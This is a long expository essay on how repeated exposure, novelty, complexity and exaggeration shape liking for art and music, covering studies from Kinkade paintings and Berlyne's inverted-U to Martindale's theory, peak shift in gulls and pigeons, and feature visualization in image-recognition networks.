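An experiment that separates familiarity from merit also needs bad paintings. In *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues describe one that used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of popular landscapes whose work critics have called kitsch, and John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter. They chose Millais paintings that were not widely known and roughly matched Kinkade's subjects and colours. According to the press release *University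 of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings at different frequencies over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their ratings of Millais did not change significantly with exposure.

The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports instead that over 100 students took part, including a control group, and that students liked Millais more after exposure. The 57 may have been only the students who saw the paintings in class. The two accounts of Millais can both be right only if the rise was too small to be statistically significant. If so, the experiment is good evidence that exposure can lower liking, but weak evidence that it raises liking for good art.

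Meskin and colleagues think that repeated viewing let students see what was wrong with the Kinkades, as several drinks reveal the faults of a badly made beer. Their study cannot establish this, because it compares only two painters, who differ in much more than quality. Students might have tired faster of Kinkade's bright colours. Or they might have disliked his paintings from the start, in which case the salience account could also predict a fall in liking. Separating these explanations would require many painters, good and bad, whose work people liked equally at first. Meskin is more cautious on his website, and in *Bad Art* he writes that exposure to bad art "may decrease" liking for it.

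Meskin and colleagues propose repeated exposure as a rough test of quality, in which people should come to like bad art less and other art more. When choosing material for follow-up experiments, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan, whose work one critic had described in terms of its "badness". They came to like his paintings more with exposure, so they dropped him, reasoning that truly bad paintings would have become less likeable. This way of choosing paintings makes the test hard to fail, because removing any bad painting that people come to like more leaves only those that fit the prediction.

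### When repetition lowers liking

Besides the initial reaction, several features of an experiment affect whether repetition helps or hurts, including the complexity of the stimuli. Bornstein found that six of nine published studies showed a stronger exposure effect for complex stimuli than for simple ones, perhaps because people keep noticing new things in a complex picture. With abstract paintings, though, one experiment found a stronger effect for the complex ones and another for the simple ones.

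Spacing matters too. The listeners who tired of a favourite chorus heard it 20 times in a row, whereas Cutting never showed the same painting on consecutive class days. Bornstein found no significant effect in experiments that repeated a single item, though Montoya and colleagues found an inverted U in both single-item and mixed sequences. A longer delay before the rating, up to two weeks, also seems to strengthen the effect, plausibly because boredom wears off in that time and familiarity doesn't.

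The timing of the ratings may matter for the same reason. In a typical mere-exposure experiment, people look at the items first and rate them afterwards. In studies of how people tire of art, they usually rate each item every time it appears, while any boredom is fresh. They may also compare each viewing with the last or repeat their previous answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, suggest that this difference explains some of the conflicting results. They had 40 people judge photographs of buildings as beautiful or not in two rounds, with a two-minute break in between. Half of the photographs were ordinary and half were multiple exposures, which layered nine shots into one hard-to-read image. People called the ordinary photographs beautiful 59% of the time in the first round and 57% in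 the second, compared with 30% and 31% for the multiple exposures. Neither change was significant.

Electrical recordings from the scalp did change on the second viewing of the ordinary photographs, when a slow brain response that researchers associate with sustained attention became weaker. The response did not drop significantly for the multiple-exposure photographs. People may therefore have become less engaged with the ordinary photographs before their ratings changed. They may also just have been tired, since every second viewing came in the second half of the session. No group rated the photographs only afterwards, so the experiment cannot show how much the timing of ratings matters. Harrison and Crandall had a similar problem in 1972. They collected ratings after exposure and found that liking rose, but they had also used complex characters where an earlier experiment used simple shapes,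 so either change could have been responsible.

### What a first-reaction test misses

A single test like the one the jingle won also favours designs that are already familiar over ones that people would come to like with exposure. Suppose an app has two possible designs. The conventional one scores 6, and further exposure adds almost nothing because users have already seen thousands like it. The unusual one scores 5 at first and, following Zajonc's logarithm, gains 0.5 each time the number of exposures doubles. The last column applies the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula to the difference between their scores.

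| Exposures | Conventional design | Unusual design | Share of people choosing the unusual design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 27% |
| 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 38% |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 62% |
| 16 | 6 | 7 | 73% |

The numbers are invented, but the error is systematic, because people have already had their early exposures to anything that looks familiar and have had none to a new design. Cutting's students showed the same bias on a small scale. A publisher who polled the class that had not seen the slides would have favoured the better-known paintings, but a few two-second viewings of the lesser-known ones were enough to remove that preference.

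Because logarithmic gains come early, a developer may not need a very long trial to detect them. In the table, half of the total gain occurs by the fourth exposure.

Whoever controls how often people see something can also influence how they rate it. If a company shows users its preferred design nine times and the alternative three times, users may rate the preferred design higher just because they saw it more often. Showing both equally often removes that advantage, but the result will still depend on how far apart the viewings are and when users give their ratings.

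## Novelty and the inverted-U curve of preference

Repetition makes people tire of some things and grow fond of others. Around 1970, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that the effect depends on how stimulating the thing is at first. If it is too stimulating, people like it more as it becomes familiar, and if it is only just stimulating enough, they tire of it.

### Arousal potential and the Wundt curve

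Berlyne called a stimulus's power to excite its arousal potential. *Aesthetic Evolution* (Martindale, 1986) lists three sources of arousal potential in Berlyne's theory: physical properties, such as pitch, hue or intensity; meaning, such as a crucifixion scene has for a believer; and collative properties, such as novelty, complexity and surprise. Berlyne called this last group collative because people notice these properties by comparing a stimulus with others or with what they expected.

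In Berlyne's theory, people most like stimuli with a medium amount of arousal potential. Psychologists call this inverted U the Wundt curve because Wilhelm Wundt proposed one in the nineteenth century for how pleasant people find simple stimuli, such as lights of different intensity.

The curve can come from two opposing responses, a reward response that starts at low arousal potential and an aversion response that starts later but can grow larger. Yanagisawa (2021), in *Free-Energy Model of Emotion Potential*, describes a version in which both responses are S-shaped. Let S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same function that turned score gaps into choice probabilities in the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. With invented numbers, liking H at arousal potential a could be

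H(a) = 10 × S(a − 3) − 16 × S(a − 7).

Reward reaches half its maximum of 10 at a = 3, and aversion reaches half its maximum of 16 at a = 7. Liking peaks at about 7.0 when a is 4.7, where reward is at 85% of its maximum and aversion is at 9%. At a = 8, reward is nearly at its maximum, but aversion exceeds it and liking falls to −1.8.

Suppose each hearing of a piece of music lowers its arousal potential by 1, until it reaches 0. A simple tune starts at 4 and a difficult piece at 8.

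| Hearing | Tune: arousal potential | Tune: liking | Difficult piece: arousal potential | Difficult piece: liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.6 | 8 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.7 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.6 |

The tune starts just below the peak, so it can only become duller. Liking for the difficult piece rises to the peak by the fourth hearing and then falls, as it does for the tune. In the notation of the first section, r(x, h) = H(a(x, h)), so exposure changes liking only by changing a. This one formula covers both the item that faded and the item that people grew to like, which needed separate formulas in the first section.

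In Berlyne's two-factor theory, repeated exposure makes a stimulus easier to take in, which is pleasant, but also more tedious. A simple stimulus is easy to take in from the start, so tedium soon outweighs the pleasure, whereas a complex one can keep getting easier for longer. The two theories make similar predictions about simple and complex stimuli, but in the two-factor theory a complex piece can become boring without becoming simple.

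### The dispute over 57 studies

Researchers have tested the curve most often with music, and they disagree about how well the results support it. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies from the previous 115 years and judged 50 compatible with the inverted U, five mixed and two completely incompatible. But Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, cite the same review as finding the curve in only 15 of the 57.

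The counts differ because Chmiel and Schubert accepted a "segmented" inverted U. They could call a study compatible even if liking only rose or only fell with complexity, because the music may have covered just one side of the peak. Gold and colleagues don't explain how they picked their 15, but they seem to have counted only studies that showed the full curve. They say many of the others suggested a preference for familiar or typical music. If the 15 are among the 50, 35 studies support the theory only by the looser standard.

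The looser standard has some logic, because liking in the formula above falls steadily between a = 5 and a = 8. A researcher who happened to choose pieces in that range would find a falling line even if the theory were true. But the same reasoning can explain almost any result. A rising line would mean the music was all on the simple side of the peak, a falling line would mean it was all on the complex side, and a flat line might mean it was clustered around the peak. Only a result such as a dip in the middle would clearly contradict the theory.

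Researchers do reason this way. In *Sweet spot in music*, some listeners' liking only rose or only fell with complexity, and the researchers suggested that these listeners' peaks may have lain outside the range of the excerpts. In *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning*, a straight line fitted the ratings about as well as an inverted U, and the researchers suggested that their melodies had covered too narrow a range. Both explanations may be correct, but inferring where the peak was after seeing the ratings doesn't test the theory.

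A better test would measure complexity independently of liking and use music from both sides of the likely peak. Gold and colleagues tried to do this with a computer model trained on 903 Western melodies, mostly folk songs. The model estimates the probability p of each note given the notes before it, and the note's surprise is −log₂ p, so a note with a 1 in 2 chance scores 1 and a note with a 1 in 16 chance scores 4. A melody's average surprise, weighted by note length, explained 13% of the variation in how unexpected a separate group of listeners found the music, which makes it a real but rough measure of how surprising music sounds to people.

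In the first experiment, 43 people rated 55 melodies of about 30 seconds each, and the researchers discarded listeners' ratings of melodies they recognized. Liking followed an inverted U as surprise increased. This curve fitted significantly better than a straight line but explained only slightly more of the variation in ratings (26.3% versus 25.3%). The fitted coefficients put the peak about 1.2 standard deviations below the average melody's surprise, so for most of the melodies, more surprise meant less liking. Gold and colleagues acknowledge that they had few very simple melodies, which leaves the rising side of the curve less well tested.

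Their second experiment, which tested 27 new listeners on 12 of the melodies chosen to cover the full range, gives stronger evidence on this point. The inverted U appeared again, this time with its peak near the middle of the range, and 23 of the 27 listeners had individual curves that bent in the predicted direction.

Gold and colleagues think the curve reflects the pleasure of learning. Listeners learn nothing from a completely predictable melody, and a random one has no pattern to learn. If this is right, people should like surprises more when the rest of the melody gives them firm expectations. The first experiment somewhat supported this. Listeners preferred the least surprising melodies when the melodies were uncertain throughout, but when the context was stable, they liked moderately surprising melodies about as much as the least surprising ones. This difference fell just short of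 statistical significance.

Listeners' years of unmeasured exposure to familiar styles complicate all these experiments. Zioga, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music*, avoided this problem by teaching 40 non-musicians an artificial musical grammar, a set of rules for which notes can follow which. After three days of training, participants judged the last notes of new melodies and were more likely to call a note pleasant if its probability was intermediate than if it was very high or very low. Those who had composed the least creative melodies with the grammar preferred more probable notes.

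*Null effect of perceived drum pattern complexity on the experience of groove* reports no inverted U for 40 drum patterns taken from pop, rock and funk recordings and chosen to cover the normal range of complexity in those styles. In an earlier study that found the curve, the experimenters had composed 14 of the 50 patterns themselves. Musicians may already avoid rhythms that are much too simple or much too complex, in which case ratings of existing music would be weak evidence of what happens when an optimizer goes beyond that range.

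### Does repetition move music along the curve?

The table above also depends on the claim that hearing a piece repeatedly has the same effect as making it simpler. Gold and colleagues' second experiment tested this by playing people the 12 melodies seven times in one sitting. If repetition lowered arousal potential, liking for the most surprising melodies should have risen while liking for the simplest ones fell. Instead, liking fell for all the melodies, and the inverted U kept its shape. Gold and colleagues conclude that the listeners were probably bored, and that knowing a particular melody affects liking differently from being able to predict melodies of its kind.

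Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, found the opposite change with repetition. Fifteen people listened to 40 instrumental excerpts in popular styles, chosen at four levels of complexity based on ratings by eight musicians. They heard every excerpt 28 times, once a day for about four weeks, usually at home or in the car while doing something else, and gave ratings at the first, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings. Liking rose at all four levels, and the complex excerpts gained no more than the simple ones. Liking declined slightly in four people late in the experiment, almost always for the two simplest levels, but none of these declines was statistically significant.

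The two experiments may have produced different results because their conditions differed. Madison and Schiölde observe that liking usually falls when the music has a single melodic line, is synthetic, or repeats within one session. Gold and colleagues used synthetic, single-line melodies and repeated them within one session. Attention could also matter. In an experiment that Madison and Schiölde cite, people who heard music in the background while attending to speech liked it more as presentations increased, up to 32, whereas people who listened closely liked it less after 32.

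Neither result matches the table, in which the tune should lose appeal while the difficult piece gains it. Ratings of Madison and Schiölde's excerpts might have started to fall after more than 28 hearings, but this is another explanation after the fact. Their experiment has other weaknesses. The participants were interested enough in music to listen for 40 minutes a day, and the excerpts came from the researchers' own record collections. Everyone heard every excerpt equally often, so there was no unrepeated music to show whether the ratings would have risen anyway. Still, the result agrees with Montoya and colleagues' meta-analysis of mere exposure, which found an inverted U for pictures but not for sounds.

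Two studies with longer gaps between hearings give the theory partial support. Chmiel and Schubert (2019), in *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, played five pieces ten times each to 94 people over three weeks. Liking followed an inverted U with perceived complexity and unusualness, but rose in a straight line with familiarity. They interpret the line as part of an inverted U. The two most unusual pieces stayed unpopular over all ten hearings.

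An earlier study, Chmiel and Schubert's *Emptying rooms* (2018), tracked liking for two pieces over three weekly hearings. Ratings of a moderately unusual piece changed as the theory predicts, but ratings of an extreme one did not, and in 32% of individual cases they stayed near the bottom of the scale. Chmiel and Schubert conclude that the inverted U may break down for extreme music. The result may still be consistent with the formula above, because the formula's aversion response also levels off. Under the formula, liking for a piece that starts at a = 15 rises only from −5.99 to −5.96 over three hearings, and people would not begin to like it until the ninth. A listener who gives up after three cannot tell whether they would eventually like the piece or it is just bad.

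### Liking and the cost of seeing

Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025) propose in *Less is more* that energy use partly explains why people dislike too much complexity. The visual system uses about 44% of the brain's energy, and they argue that people may find images more pleasant when processing them takes less energy.

Researchers first used a neural network trained to recognize objects and scenes, and counted how many of its artificial neurons became active for each of 4,914 images. More than a thousand people had rated how much they enjoyed looking at the images. Images that activated more of the network got lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.16. Only 18 of 1,000 untrained copies of the network had a more negative correlation, so the relationship seems to depend partly on having learned to recognize things. The researchers then used brain scans of four people viewing the images and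 found the same pattern in most visual areas, with the strongest correlation, −0.10, in an area that processes scenes.

These correlations are small, since a correlation of −0.10 explains about 1% of the variation. A model that weighted each layer of the network separately explained 13%. Tang and colleagues didn't manipulate energy use, and they point out that it may vary with other things, such as complexity. The images were also typical scenes that people saw only briefly, which may have favoured images that are easy to process.

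Even if the energy explanation is right, it covers only the falling side of the curve. A blank wall takes very little energy to see, but hardly anyone enjoys staring at one. Tang and colleagues found positive correlations with liking in some brain regions outside the visual system, including ones that researchers associate with thinking about oneself, and they speculate that these could help explain the rising side. They also suggest that repeated viewing makes an image more boring but reduces the energy needed to process it. A simple image needs little energy to begin with, so the reduction is too small to make up for the boredom. This would give Berlyne's two-factor theory a physical basis, but they did not test whether liking changed with repeated viewing.

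### Martindale's theory of escalating novelty

Colin Martindale, a psychologist at the University of Maine, applied Berlyne's ideas to the history of art, most fully in *The Clockwork Muse* (1990). He argued that artists must keep producing work that differs from what already exists, and that audiences choose what pleases them. Because audiences habituate to each style, later work in that style has less arousal potential for them, and the next artists have to increase it to hold their interest.

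In the formula above, poems at the peak have an arousal potential of 4.7 for the readers of the day, who give them a liking score of 7.0. Once those readers have habituated by 1 unit, similar poems reach only 3.7 and liking falls to 6.1. The next poets restore liking to 7.0 by adding 1 unit of novelty. After three such rounds, readers like the new poems as much as the first readers liked theirs, but the new poems would have had an arousal potential of 7.7 for the first readers, who would have scored them −0.8. Martindale's example is the distance from a Bach fugue to John Cage's *4′33″*, which consists entirely of silence. He argues that Cage's piece makes sense only to someone who knows the small steps between the two.

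Martindale thinks that artists are left with novelty, complexity and surprise because the other ways of raising arousal potential run out. Paintings can get only so large and music only so loud, and poets can hardly use intensity at all. Meaning reaches a limit too. If painters all paint the crucifixion already, they cannot choose a weightier subject.

Martindale predicted from this that novelty, complexity and unpredictability would rise steadily through the history of an art form. He also predicted that dreamlike content, made of remote and illogical associations, would rise within each style as artists searched further for something new, then fall when a new style provided an easier source of novelty. He reports that his quantitative studies of poetry, painting and music support both predictions. *The Muse and the Clockwork in the Clockwork Muse* (2015), a retrospective review of his book,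 reports that he used content analysis, which measures features of texts, to study poetry and short stories.

The prediction about dreamlike content is the better test of the theory. Other theorists, such as Herbert Spencer, had already claimed that art moves from simple to complex without appealing to boredom, so a steady rise in complexity can't show that habituation is the cause. A repeated rise and fall in dreamlike content that coincides with changes of style is harder to explain without habituation.

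Wundt and the art historian Arnold Hauser had criticized earlier versions of the theory on the grounds that boredom is individual. They asked why one generation's boredom should affect the next, which has not seen the old work as often. Martindale replied that audiences change gradually. Nearly everyone who read French poetry on 1 January 1650 was still reading it the next day, and the few newcomers had to catch up with the majority's taste.

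Berlyne raised the case of ancient Egyptian art, which changed extremely slowly. Martindale answered that much Egyptian painting was sealed in tombs, where nobody could tire of it. He predicted more generally that art changes faster the more often people see it, so living-room furniture should change faster than bedroom furniture, and everyday clothes faster than formal ones. These comparisons are useful because anyone can check them without estimating how bored the audience was.

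Scholars in the humanities complained that the theory reduces art history to a meaningless quest for novelty and leaves out individual artists. Martindale accepted much of the point about individuals, but he argued that artists' other aims vary unsystematically, while the pressure for novelty is constant and so produces the long-term trends. He also believed that society mostly affects how fast art changes, by raising or lowering people's general level of arousal. This makes the theory harder to refute, because lasting excitement should speed up change and a sudden crisis should slow it down, and a historian can usually find one or the other to fit the result.

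Recent popular music does not fit Martindale's theory neatly. Madison and Schiölde cite research showing that it has become less complex since the 1960s, with more restricted sequences of pitches and less varied timbre. However, Martindale allowed that arousal potential sometimes declines. Producers may also have raised it through intensity rather than complexity, as in the competition over loudness described in a later section.

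The 28-hearing experiment raises a more basic difficulty, because its listeners did not get bored. Artists hear and see far more of their own art form than the public does, and Martindale expected art to change faster when artists work mainly for one another, so artists' boredom may drive much of the escalation. If so, a system trained on the ratings of critics or professional musicians would be under more pressure to produce novelty than one trained on the ratings of ordinary listeners.

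## Peak shift and supernormal stimuli

In Martindale's theory, artists exaggerate because their audience has tired of the previous style. But exaggeration can also draw a stronger reaction on first contact, through two effects that are easy to confuse. Peak shift occurs after an animal has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one. The animal then responds most to a stimulus displaced from the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one. A supernormal stimulus exaggerates a natural one and draws a stronger response. It needs no training, because it can act on a response the animal was born with.

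### Gull chicks and the red rod

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food for them. In 1950, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck reported showing chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The model that drew the most pecks hardly looked like a head. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, describes it as a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip.

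Tinbergen's gull work is reputed to be flawed because of a separate experiment, which tested the colour of the patch. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues re-examined the data he published in 1948 and found that chicks had pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others. He adjusted the figures, then described the experiment as if he had shown every model equally often. Ten Cate examined these changing accounts in a companion paper and related them partly to "expectancy biases", according to the abstract reprinted in Machteld (2013). *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes a *Nature* news report that compared the experiment to an anecdote growing more legendary each time Tinbergen told it.

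Ten Cate and colleagues then ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original models. The red-patched model did not rank first when they showed it more often than the others, but it did when they showed all the models equally often. The order of the other models stayed the same. Tinbergen's correction was therefore roughly right, although he never ran the experiment that would have justified it. The chicks had lost interest in the red patch disproportionately because they saw it so often, which hid the fact that red would have topped a ranking of first reactions.

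Neither version included the red rod, so the correction doesn't affect that result. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this idea on lesser black-backed gulls, a related species, and found little support for it. The idea also doesn't explain the appeal of the white rings, which Tinbergen and Perdeck attributed to contrast. Nor does it explain why black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gull chicks respond to supernormal models, since their parents have no red patch.

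Ross-Smith found some evidence for another explanation, that the rod resembles food. Chicks chose food items that shared its red colour, thinness or white stripes. But the experiments could not rule out that the preference for the rod is a by-product of how the chicks' nervous system works and has no function.

The rod may also have changed how chicks treated ordinary models. In one set of tests, most models had at least three of the rod's features, and in another, most had only one. Chicks pecked at the same plain control model about twice as often in the first set. Ross-Smith suggests that the attractive models raised the chicks' general level of pecking. This is the opposite of the contrast effect researchers proposed for lottery winners.

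### Hanson's pigeons and Spence's model

*Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) summarizes Hanson's classic 1959 demonstration of peak shift in pigeons. The pigeons got food for responding to green light at 550 nanometres (nm) and none for responding to slightly yellower light at 560 nm. When Hanson tested them on other wavelengths, they strongly preferred 540 nm to the 550 nm that had earned them food. Their responses dropped sharply at 530 nm and below.

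The American psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed a model in 1937 that explains the result. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weaker for less similar ones, a pattern called a generalization gradient. Non-reward builds up a tendency not to respond, with its own gradient around the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response to any stimulus is the first tendency minus the second.

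*Making Decisions under Ambiguity* represents both gradients as bell curves. If each has a width (standard deviation) of 15 nm, and the inhibitory one is half as strong as the excitatory one, then at wavelength x

excitation E(x) = e^(−(x − 550)²/450)

inhibition I(x) = 0.5 × e^(−(x − 560)²/450)

response R(x) = E(x) − I(x)

where 450 is 2 × 15².

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
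|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 535 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 545 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 555 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The shift happens because the excitatory curve is flat at its top, while the inhibitory curve is still steep there. A small step from 550 nm towards shorter wavelengths therefore reduces inhibition but barely reduces excitation. The response rises until the two slopes are equal, where (550 − x) × E(x) = (560 − x) × I(x), at about 545.2 nm.

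With these numbers, the predicted response is about equal at 540 and 550 nm, whereas Hanson's pigeons clearly preferred 540. Raising the inhibitory weight from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the peak to about 542 nm, which fits them better. If the weight stays at 0.5 but the unrewarded light is at 590 nm, the peak moves by only about half a nanometre, so an unrewarded stimulus similar to the rewarded one distorts the response much more than an obviously different one. *When time matters* explains that unrewarded stimuli at equal distances on either side of the rewarded one should produce inhibitory gradients that cancel, leaving the peak where it was.

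Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, describe a related account based on features. Two similar greens activate many of the same elements in the animal's perception, and reward strengthens these shared elements while non-reward weakens them. The most strength therefore goes to elements that the rewarded green activates much more than the unrewarded one. A colour slightly further from the unrewarded green than the rewarded green is activates more of these elements.

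Spence's subtraction correctly predicts the direction of the shift, but it less reliably predicts how much animals respond. Because R(x) is lower than E(x) everywhere in the formula, an animal also trained with an unrewarded stimulus should respond less than one trained on the rewarded stimulus alone. Pigeons often respond more, an effect called behavioural contrast, which *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* treats together with peak shift. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* fitted the same kind of combined curves to the responses of ants that had learned to tell odours apart, and the curves only partly accounted for those responses.

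### How an unfamiliar stimulus can win

In one experiment, researchers raised some chicks from hatching under yellow sodium light, which has a single wavelength of 589 nm, then trained them to respond to light at 590 nm but not at 580 nm. The chicks extrapolated from these two wavelengths and responded most to colours beyond 590 nm, which they had never seen. Their peak shifted as much as that of chicks raised in white light.

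Evolution can leave responses undetermined in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the redness of real parents' bills ranges from 4 to 6. One chick pecks twice for every unit of redness, without limit. Another does the same up to a redness of 6, but never pecks more than 12 times. Both chicks peck 8 times at the palest real bill and 12 times at the reddest, so they get the same amount of food, and natural selection cannot favour one over the other. But at a painted rod with a redness of 10, the first chick pecks 20 times and the second 12. Which kind of chick exists depends on which nervous system is easier to build, or on what other functions the same wiring has.

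Ross-Smith lists several species with such hidden preferences. Female least auklets, small seabirds, prefer males with artificial crests like those of related species, though their own males have none. Females of one frog species prefer mating calls with an extra ending that their own males never produce. Some of these preferences may have evolved for another purpose. Females of several fish species prefer red mates even where males aren't red, perhaps because an attraction to red helps them find nutritious food.

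The risk of error is also often one-sided. A chick that pecks at pale or brownish objects wastes effort, because many of them are not bills, but in a nest there may be nothing redder than a bill to peck at by mistake. Selection would then favour a response that rises with redness, with no pressure for it to fall again. This resembles Hanson's training, with the unrewarded stimuli all on one side. Some researchers consider peak shift and supernormal responses essentially the same phenomenon, while others place them on a continuum according to how much they depend on experience. An important difference is that peak shift exaggerates features animals have already learned about, while a supernormal preference can favour an entirely new one, such as a crest.

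Neither effect implies that more is always better. Hanson's pigeons lost interest by 530 nm, and Ross-Smith notes that supernormal preferences have a direction but do not necessarily continue without limit. An exaggerated stimulus can also work against an animal's interests well before the animal's response declines. For example, some small songbirds preferred to sit on a bright dummy egg so large that they kept sliding off it. The next section examines how researchers have applied the same reasoning to people and rich foods.

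### When people follow a rule instead

Animals trained like Hanson's pigeons respond less at the extremes, but people in similar experiments often don't. If someone learns to sort two greys into "darker" and "lighter", they can sort near-black and near-white even more accurately, because the rule is easiest to apply there. In most such experiments, people's accuracy keeps rising with distance from the training examples.

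Livesey and McLaren tested whether peak shift appears when people can't form a rule. They trained 32 people to press one key for a slightly yellower green and another for a slightly bluer green, with an unrelated task between the colours to prevent direct comparison. The difference was very small, and accuracy reached only 67% by the end of training. Participants then sorted 15 hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue. At first, accuracy was highest a few steps beyond the trained greens and lower at the extremes, as in animals. As people saw the whole range during the test, this pattern changed, and accuracy kept rising towards the extremes. In a second experiment, the results depended on whether people could describe the difference between the two greens.

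Lee and Livesey showed that people can also fall back on similarity after learning a rule. Their participants sorted patterns of nine coloured circles by hue or size. Accuracy kept rising towards the extremes in the group for which the learned rule applied on every test trial, but the group for which it applied on only half the trials showed a peak shift.

If people judge pictures by a rule such as "the more colourful one is better", they may keep favouring exaggeration far beyond the pictures they learned the rule from, because the rule sets no limit. If they judge by similarity to good pictures they have seen, they should favour exaggeration only a little beyond those pictures. However, both studies measured whether people sorted stimuli correctly, and someone can be sure that a colour belongs with the blues without enjoying it.

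### Art as peak shift

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein made peak shift one of the main principles in their 1999 paper *The Science of Art*. They argued that a rat rewarded for choosing a rectangle over a square will respond even more to a longer, thinner rectangle, because it has learned that the oblong shape matters. They thought artists produce a similar effect by finding what makes a subject distinctive and exaggerating it, which excites the viewer's brain more than the subject itself would.

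Caricature is Ramachandran and Hirstein's clearest case. If m is the average face, f is a particular face and k is the amount of exaggeration, the caricature is m + k(f − m). Setting k to 1 reproduces the face exactly. If the average nose is 50 mm long and this person's is 55 mm, setting k to 1.5 makes it 57.5 mm. They suggested testing whether a caricature is a stronger stimulus by measuring whether it raises people's skin conductance more than a photograph of the same person does.

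Research on face recognition supports part of the claim. In 1987, Rhodes, Brennan and Carey used a computer to exaggerate line drawings of people the participants knew. Participants identified the caricatures faster than accurate drawings, but the version they judged the best likeness was only about 16% more distinctive than the real face. Exaggeration therefore improved likeness only when it was slight, as peak shift would predict.

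But recognizing a face isn't the same as finding the picture beautiful. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, mentions proposals that link the vividness of caricature to diagnostic features, which set one person apart from others, but link beauty to typical ones. If those proposals are right, exaggerating a person's distinctive features makes a drawing more vivid but less beautiful. Some exaggeration is flattering, though. Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and similar age, and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips in the portraits. The comparison doesn't show whether viewers would have liked accurate portraits less.

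The art historian Ernst Gombrich replied to Ramachandran and Hirstein in 2000 that their idea of art was recent and not shared by everyone, and that few of the objects in a great museum conform to their laws. The philosopher John Hyman objected to their explanation of Indian goddess sculptures as exaggerations of the female form. He argued that this explains at most why viewers find a certain kind of body attractive. The same explanation would apply to a pin-up, so it doesn't explain what makes the sculpture good as a sculpture.

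Hyman's objection matters more for art criticism than for optimization, because a system rewarded for people's reactions to images gains from showing an attractive body whether or not the image is good art. Gombrich's objection is a problem for both, because if peak shift explains reactions to only a small share of images, it can't predict how a system will change the others.

The theory is also easy to apply after the fact. Hanson could predict which way the peak would move because he knew which wavelength had gone unrewarded, but nobody has specified the unrewarded stimulus for a viewer looking at a Monet. Almost any departure from realism exaggerates something, so a critic can decide which dimension was exaggerated after seeing the painting. Caricature is a better test because its formula fixes the direction of exaggeration in advance.

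### Art as sensory optimization

Owain Evans, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, approached the question through image-recognition networks. Training normally adjusts a network's numerical weights to make it better at labelling photographs. In feature visualization, the weights stay fixed and the picture changes instead. The computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability the network assigns to a label such as "dog", adjusts all the pixels to raise that probability, and repeats. Some of the resulting images look like dogs, although the network learned only to tell dogs from other things.

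Deep Dream is a variant that maximizes the activity of a whole layer of the network. It turned the meatballs in one photograph into dog heads with quite subtle changes. Dogs appear so often because the standard training set, ImageNet, requires the network to distinguish 120 breeds. A network trained on photographs of places produces arches and windows instead. As with Hanson's pigeons, the exaggeration depends on which distinctions had to be learned.

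Evans combines feature visualization with style transfer, which redraws the content of one image in the style of another. He calls the general process sensory optimization, and gives it three properties:

- Small successive changes move an image towards a chosen pattern of activity in a visual recognition system.
- The image activates features of that system more strongly than the images the system learned from.
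- The image is in a different medium or style from those images, such as a woodcut instead of a photograph.

Evans hypothesizes that any system with human-level vision that can do this can make and understand basic visual art, and that people can do it. If so, art needs no special instinct or learned visual language, and would come from people's ability to recognize objects and their general intelligence. As evidence that understanding pictures takes little learning, Evans cites two professors in the 1960s who kept their son away from pictures until he was 19 months old. He recognized line drawings immediately, though he had accidentally seen a few pictures before.

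One objection is that people can't adjust a million pixels at once or observe the activity of their own neurons. Evans replies that they can search by trial and error, one stroke at a time, and speed this up by planning and learning from others. A painter can also judge whether a drawn ear looks typical, which may roughly substitute for reading a neuron's activity. The search can extend over generations, as when medieval painters made small changes to earlier Madonnas. Martindale also describes a chain of artists, but his artists work for an audience that keeps changing, while Evans's gradually find stronger stimuli for a visual system that stays much the same.

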